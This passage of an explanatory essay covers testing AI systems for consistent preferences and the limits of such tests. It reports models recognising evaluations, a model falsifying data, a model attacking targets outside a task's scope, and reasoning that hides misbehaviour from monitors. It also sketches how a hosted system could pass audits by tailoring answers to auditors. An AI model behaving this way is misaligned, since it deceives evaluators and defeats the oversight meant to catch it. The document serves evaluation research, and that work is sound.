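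Such picks can still leave her worse off. If she starts with the better-paid teaching job and makes the first two choices as swaps, she ends up in the same job at lower pay. The excuse could also be made for any set of choices, since a system with no preferences at all could pick anything. A small improvement to one option helps to tell incomparability from indifference. If she were indifferent between teaching and nursing, the raise would have made her prefer teaching.

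Tastes may also change during the test. Someone who orders soup on Monday and salad on Friday may have a consistent ranking on each day. Repeating the first questions at the end, as in the earlier protocol, would reveal such a change.

### Describing the options more finely

In each of these defences except indifference and incompleteness, the objection is that the tester treated two different things as one option, such as steak from an unknown kitchen and steak from a good one. Rubinstein and Salant note that a chooser need not perceive objects objectively, so the tester's list of options may not match the system's.

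Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, examines this reply using an example from John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle. If staying at home is treated as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not, they instead form a ranking, from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice.

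Redescribing the options can explain away a failed test, but it works for everyone. Filipović imagines Herb, who only wants a good return on his shares but prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb can remove this cycle by splitting Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". With menus, the tester could likewise treat "a from {a,b}" and "a from {a,b,c}" as different options. No option would then appear on two menus, so every choice function would satisfy contraction consistency.

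Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Equivalently, we can keep the finer description but require a rational agent to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Maurice may count staying at home as two different outcomes, because cowardice makes one of them worse. Herb may not do the same with holding Fiat shares, because the alternative he rejects does not affect their return.

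Broome's rule requires a judgement about which single preferences are reasonable. This conflicts with the view of many decision theorists that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, and the judgement can also be difficult. In Filipović's version of the story, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly for having refused to visit them. If feeling silly counts as a real difference, it's hard to see why Herb's dislike of particular pairings should not. If it doesn't count, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

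Other proposals try to avoid this judgement. Dreier would also ask Maurice hypothetical questions, such as whether he would prefer home to mountaineering if staying at home were not cowardly. A "no" would mean that his preferences are intransitive. Filipović replies that Herb could give suitable answers to all such questions and still have cyclic preferences. Mamou argues that decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the agent, which leaves open what Herb may call relevant. Money pumps do not settle the question either. A trader could charge Maurice for each swap in the cycle, but this proves that Maurice has made a mistake only if one assumes that "home" is the same outcome each time.

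Filipović concludes that requirements such as transitivity hold in some domains but not others. This is a smaller problem for someone testing a black box than for a general theory of rationality, because the people who use a system for a particular job can often say which differences matter to that job. For example, if a company compares a model's scores across calls, a score that depends on the other labels causes trouble even if there is a good reason for the dependence.

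### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, keep the options as defined and also record the circumstances of each choice, which they call a frame. A frame is observable information that affects a choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of names on a ballot, a default setting or a deadline. Each observation then consists of a menu A, a frame f and the pick c(A,f), so the tester can check an axiom separately within each frame.

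Suppose someone picks the best option on the menu when in a good mood and the worst when in a bad one. Within each mood, the picks fit a ranking. But a tester who ignores mood will see that the person never picks the middle option from a menu of three, yet sometimes picks it when it is paired with either of the others. No fixed preferences explain that pattern.

Frames can also help identify the rule when the picks within a frame violate an axiom. Suppose a chooser considers only the first n options it notices and picks the best of those. It notices x first, then y, then z, but prefers z to y and y to x. When n is 2, it picks y from {x,y,z} but z from {y,z}, which violates contraction consistency. If the tester can control n, perhaps with a time limit, they can learn both orders by offering pairs. Setting n to 1 shows which option the chooser notices first, and setting n to 2 shows which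 it prefers. Without a record of n, the tester can't tell the two orders apart.

This explanation can fail too. For example, if a beats b when n is 1, then picking b from any menu that contains a when n is 1 would contradict the explanation.

The method still requires a judgement about what is relevant to the choice. Salant and Rubinstein imagine a matchmaker who chooses from the same list of men for different women. A sensible matchmaker should take the woman into account, so she isn't a frame. The order of the options in an exam question, which changed many AI systems' answers, is a much clearer case of a frame.

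### Explaining picks with several rankings

Kalai and colleagues avoid judgements about context by finding the smallest number of rankings that can explain the picks, if each pick only has to follow one of them. The diner needs two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. So does someone who takes the most moral option unless it requires too much sacrifice, in which case they take the most selfish one.

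A tester who can use any number of rankings can explain any pattern of choices. With N options, N rankings are enough, because each option can come first in one of them, but N − 1 always suffice. The tester takes any option b that the system does not pick from the full menu and, for each other option, writes a ranking with that option first and b second. When the system picks an option other than b, the ranking that starts with that option explains the pick. When the system picks b, the menu cannot be the full one, so some option x is missing, and b is the best available option in the ranking that starts with x.

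| Rule | Rankings needed with 100 options |
|---|---|
| Always pick the highest-ranked option | 1 |
| The diner's rule | 2 |
| Always pick the second-best | 7 |
| Always pick the middle option (menus of odd size) | 41 to 91 |
| Almost any choice function taken at random | 99 |

If a few rankings can explain all of a system's choices, that is strong evidence of order. With 20 options, the bound in Kalai and colleagues' proof implies that at least 99.8% of choice functions need the maximum of 19 rankings. Needing many rankings is weaker evidence of disorder, since the tea-party guest and the middle-picking voter follow rules that take one sentence to state. The number of rankings also doesn't reflect how simply one can state when each ranking applies, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is part of the appeal of the diner's explanation.

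### Looser models can still fail

With complete records, a test can allow for limited attention or a bias towards the status quo and still be demanding. Giarlotta and colleagues' result, described earlier, is that the share of choice functions that fit a model shrinks towards zero as options are added. It holds for twelve published looser models as well as for the single ranking.

The estimates start with four options, for which there are 864 different choice functions if functions that differ only in the options' names count as one. From 20 options, at least 29 groups of four can be formed such that no two groups share more than one option. No menu of two or more options then lies inside two groups, so the earlier argument about separate groups still applies. A model's share for 20 options is therefore at most its share for four options raised to the power 29.

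| Model | Choice functions explained, 4 options | Share explained, 20 options |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention: picks the best option noticed, and removing an unnoticed option does not change which others the chooser notices | 324 of 864 | Below 10⁻¹² |
| Shortlisting: eliminates options by one criterion, then picks by another | 11 of 864 | Below 10⁻⁵⁴ |
| Status quo bias | 6 of 864 | Below 10⁻⁶² |
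| One ranking | 1 of 864 | Below 10⁻⁸⁵ |

Even limited attention, which can explain more than a third of choice functions on four options, can explain fewer than one in a trillion on 20. These figures assume that the choice from every possible menu is known. Giarlotta and colleagues note that real records are rarely close to complete, and that the estimates would need reworking for partial records. A tester with choices from only 50 menus can again simulate random choosers instead of using these figures.

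### What to fix before testing

The possible excuses for a failure suggest what a tester should write down before the first query.

| Possible excuse | What to fix beforehand |
|---|---|
| The system was following a norm | Its aim, and the picks that the aim forbids on each menu |
| The menu carried information | How the tester draws the menus, and what the system knows about this |
| The system was indifferent | The number of repeats and the value of λ |
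| The system could not compare the options | Whether it may decline to choose, and how the tester will count a refusal |
| Its tastes changed | The period of the test, and the questions to repeat at the end |
| The options were not really the same | Which differences make two options distinct |
| The circumstances affected the pick | Which frames to hold constant, and which to vary and record |
| The system follows a looser rule | Which models the tester will accept, and the most rankings allowed |

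If the tester thinks of an excuse only after a failure, it may still be correct, but it needs a new test. Suppose the tester thinks of politeness after seeing the guest's two choices. Those choices cannot confirm it, but her choice from a menu of four slices can, because under the politeness rule she will take the second-largest. If she takes the largest, politeness does not explain her choices.

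## What can a passed test not show?

If a system passes every test described so far, with enough queries to make luck an unlikely explanation, the tester knows how it answered certain questions during a certain period. Relying on that result later means assuming that the system will face similar questions, that it did not behave differently because it was being tested, and that it has not changed since. Inferring what the system is trying to achieve requires further assumptions.

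### Inputs the test did not sample

The sample-size guarantees hold for questions drawn in the same way as those in the test. If 299 random checks find no violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of checks drawn this way would find one. Users may send a different mix of inputs. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the violation rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test. A limit of 1% becomes 5% when k is 5, and 100% when k is 100, which rules nothing out. If some inputs could never have come up in the test, no value of k is large enough, and the test result provides no guarantee about them.

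An extreme case is the system from an earlier section that picks the worse option from every pair but the best from every larger menu. It would usually pass a test on random menus drawn from 20 options. But if users offer only pairs, each pair is about 5,500 times as common in use as in the test, and the system picks the worse option every time.

Testers of AI models often do not know in advance which differences between inputs matter. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations. Deliberately planted behaviours can be even harder to find. Cryptographers have proved under standard assumptions that some cannot be found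 with any feasible number of queries.

### Systems that recognise a test

Even a test with the right mix of inputs can mislead if the system detects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve language models distinguish tests from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as whether the transcript probably came from a benchmark. A transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that pointed to a test. In a randomly chosen pair of one test transcript and one real transcript, the test transcript had a 76% to 89% chance of scoring higher, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

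These figures show what models can recognise when someone asks them. Developers and outside evaluators also look for signs that models recognise tests unprompted.

| Model and setting | Sign of test awareness | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, during training | Stated by the model | 80% by the end | 20% earlier in training |
| GPT-6 Astra, tests by Apollo Research | Stated in its reasoning | 41.1% | 27.7% for GPT-5.5 |
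| GPT-6 Astra, replayed work tasks | Stated in its reasoning | 9.6% | 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audits | Internal activity links awareness to a choice | 43% | 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 |

The rows use different tasks and measures, so they don't rank the models, but within each row the rate rose.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception, has twice warned that models' awareness of being tested weakens its results. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Apollo's tests of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were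 not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because awareness was so common and the testing had lasted only three days.

At these rates, stated awareness of being tested could alone hide only a limited amount of misbehaviour. If Astra behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test and behaved as usual in the other 59% of samples, its usual rate of misbehaviour would be 1.7 times the measured rate. At its highest reasoning setting, where it mentioned a test in 50.6% of samples, the usual rate would be about twice the measured one. Unstated awareness is the greater problem, because the tester can't tell which samples to discount. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5's awareness was "not always verbalized", and OpenAI warns that a model's reasoning about oversight may not stay visible in what it writes.

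Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the system does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. The newest models may be different. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on one task designed to tempt models into cheating. When the prompt included a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative.

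Awareness of being tested can also make a system look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulated network, and Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of the task. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the network might be fake. If it attacks such targets only when it correctly believes the network is fake, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets. The institute did not yet know how much this belief affected Astra's behavior. The 43% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a similar gap. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little information about whether awareness made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much.

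None of these studies tested axioms of choice. A consistency test is probably easy to recognise, because few real users send hundreds of menus that differ by one option. Putting each query in a separate session hides that pattern, but a single question about abstract portfolios may still look like an experiment. A system that followed a ranking only when it detected an experiment would still pass the test.

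### Hosted systems that change or adapt

A hosted system runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can change it after the test. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures published at launch. A tester can request a fixed version but usually has to trust the version label. Regularly resending some of the original menus can help detect changes. If an update changes 5% of a system's definite picks, a random sample of 50 original menus will include at least one changed pick about 92% of the time.

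A provider may also treat auditors differently from customers. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

A system that remembers an auditor's queries can pass without a fixed ranking. When a new menu arrives, it finds a ranking that fits all its earlier answers to that auditor and picks the highest-ranked option available. The new pick never completes a cycle, so the system passes every exact check, however many queries the auditor sends. Its choices for other customers could follow a different ranking or none. Random queries do not help, because their guarantees assume that the choice function was fixed before the tester drew the menus.

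Two auditors can expose this trick if they use accounts that the provider cannot link. Both give the system the same ten pairs of options, with no option in more than one pair. Either record alone proves nothing, because any set of answers to such pairs fits some ranking. But if the system makes up a random ranking for each account, the chance that the two records agree on all ten pairs is only 1 in 1,024. The comparison fails if the provider recognises both accounts as belonging to auditors and gives them the same prepared answers.

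### Many aims fit the same choices

Even if the system is stable and answers everyone alike, its choices may not reveal its aims. As Andrews points out, many utility functions can explain the same finite record. In the earlier example that satisfied GARP, a system bought (4,2) at prices (1,2) and (2,4) at prices (2,1). One utility function that explains both purchases is the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y, and another is x times y. These functions rank (8,1) and (3,3) differently, since the first gives them utilities of 10 and 9, while the second gives them 8 and 9.

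More queries can settle that disagreement, for example by offering those two bundles directly, but they cannot show whether a system is pursuing its aims or failing at them. A system that always picks the best option under the ranking a, b, c makes the same choices as one that always picks the worst option under the ranking c, b, a, so both satisfy contraction consistency on every menu.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider software meant to infer what people want from what they do. In their model, a reward function scores every action in every situation, and a "planner" turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and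 the planner from it.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function entirely. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show which reward function a person has. Collecting more choices does not help, because this holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

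The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations do very well by this measure:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour anyway.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner always takes the most rewarding action.
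- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and the planner always takes the least rewarding action.

Any planner and reward function that explain the behaviour also generate it, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three absurd explanations adds only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour, so it is almost as simple as an explanation can be. An explanation that people would find reasonable, with recognisable goals and particular biases, is likely to be more complex. Even if the observer found that explanation, reversing both its goals and its planner would give another of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite.

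The argument depends on the programming language used to measure an explanation's length. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest, and the argument holds only if the language is "reasonable", a term nobody has defined satisfactorily. But choosing a language because it favours the right answer would require already knowing the answer.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about goals or planning, which the observer cannot get from observation alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Tests of revealed preference start from one such assumption, that every pick is an attempt to get the best option. This assumption makes no difference to predicting more choices of the same kind, but it matters to anyone who wants to help a person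 or system achieve its aims, or to predict what it will do once its mistakes have been corrected.

### Consistent choices and bad aims

Even if the tester accepts that assumption and recovers the correct ranking, the ranking may be bad. Andrews, who advocates using these tests on AI models, stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom of expected utility while its beliefs and utility function are "terrible". A forecaster that gives a desert town a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day is coherent, so no Dutch book exists against it. The tester would have to compare its forecasts with the weather to find the problem.

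A consistent system can also have aims that are reasonable in general but wrong for its user. All twelve language models in the portfolio study by Buchanan and Foster were averse to risk, but to different degrees. A client's portfolio could therefore depend on which company's model chose it, and no consistency test would show which model suited the client.

A pass does make aims easier to examine, because it shows that at least one ranking or utility function describes the choices. Andrews suggests examining the whole set of beliefs and utility functions that fit. For a short list of options, the elimination procedure gives the full ranking, and someone can then judge whether it is acceptable, but they need a standard from outside the test. It is unclear how many AI models are consistent enough for this. Andrews notes that later stress tests found substantial inconsistency in models, so the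 earlier finding that larger models develop coherent values is in dispute.

### Unannounced and realistic tests

The most direct response to test awareness is to make tests look like ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra produce that step again. Another model simulated the results of any commands. When asked to pick the original from two versions, a judge model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

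Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these replays, far less often than in Apollo's tests, although the tasks were also different. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Astra's replays received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor's. The reduction was 57% among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, so the improvement isn't explained by stated awareness of being tested, though it might be explained by awareness that Astra didn't state.

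The same method would work for contraction consistency. The tester could take a real request with a list of options, remove one that the system did not pick, and submit the request again. This tests menus that users care about, but only those that have already come up. Replayed requests can also contain clues that they are part of a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that all the models they compared judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by others. The difference remained even when another model rewrote up to the last nine messages.

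### Monitoring in use

Monitoring covers the current version of a system on the inputs users actually send, and it can reveal problems on inputs that no tester thought of. OpenAI now monitors Astra whenever it uses tools for outside customers.

Monitoring is less suited to finding inconsistency. A monitor can often detect a harmful action from a single conversation, but finding an inconsistency requires comparing choices from overlapping menus. The arrow method works on any log of menus and picks, but a log may contain few overlaps, and customers' differing instructions can produce cycles unrelated to the system's consistency. Monitoring also often detects a bad choice only after the system has made it. Many monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning gives less evidence of misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

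### Access to internals

A tester who can see inside a system has evidence that no record of choices contains. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Before each token, the model gives every candidate i a score u(i), and the chance of choosing it is

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / (sum of exp(u(j)/τ) over all candidates j),

where τ, the "temperature", controls how random the choice is. Buchanan and Foster prove that this is the same as adding a random amount to each score, drawn from a particular distribution and scaled by τ, and choosing the highest total. Economists have long used this model for human choices, but they have to estimate the scores. For a model with public weights, the tester can read them directly.

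Reading the scores directly removes sampling noise. Distinguishing odds of 1,000 to 1 from odds of 4,000 to 1 takes thousands of repeated picks. At a temperature of 1, those odds correspond to score gaps of 6.9 and 8.3, which the tester can tell apart by reading each gap once.

The formula has the same form as Luce's, with exp(u(i)/τ) as the strength of option i. Yet the models in the portfolio study violated Luce's IIA, because the menu is part of the text the model reads and changing it can change all the scores. The formula fixes the probability ratios between possible next tokens only for one particular text. The scores therefore make a violation easy to measure but do not show that the model has stable preferences. The scores are also harder to interpret when a model reasons at length before choosing, and the companies behind most leading commercial models keep them hidden.

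Internal access can also help when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity during a test so that it behaved as it did with real users. They knew what to look for because they had trained the behaviour themselves. If a tester makes the same adjustment to an unfamiliar model and sees no change, they can't be sure whether the model was already behaving as it does with real users or the method failed to reveal a difference.

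Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, cannot yet settle such doubts. In the developer's audit behind the 43% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's internal activity connected its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The figure therefore depends on the judge's interpretation of that activity, and cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete results in the system card leave it unclear how common test awareness was.

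Armstrong and Mindermann's result assumes that the observer sees only behaviour, so better tools for inspecting a system's internals could weaken it. A system that computes a value for each option and picks the highest differs physically from one that picks the lowest, even if their choices always match. To use that difference, the tester would still have to establish that the computed value represents the system's goal rather than, say, a prediction of what its users expect it to choose.
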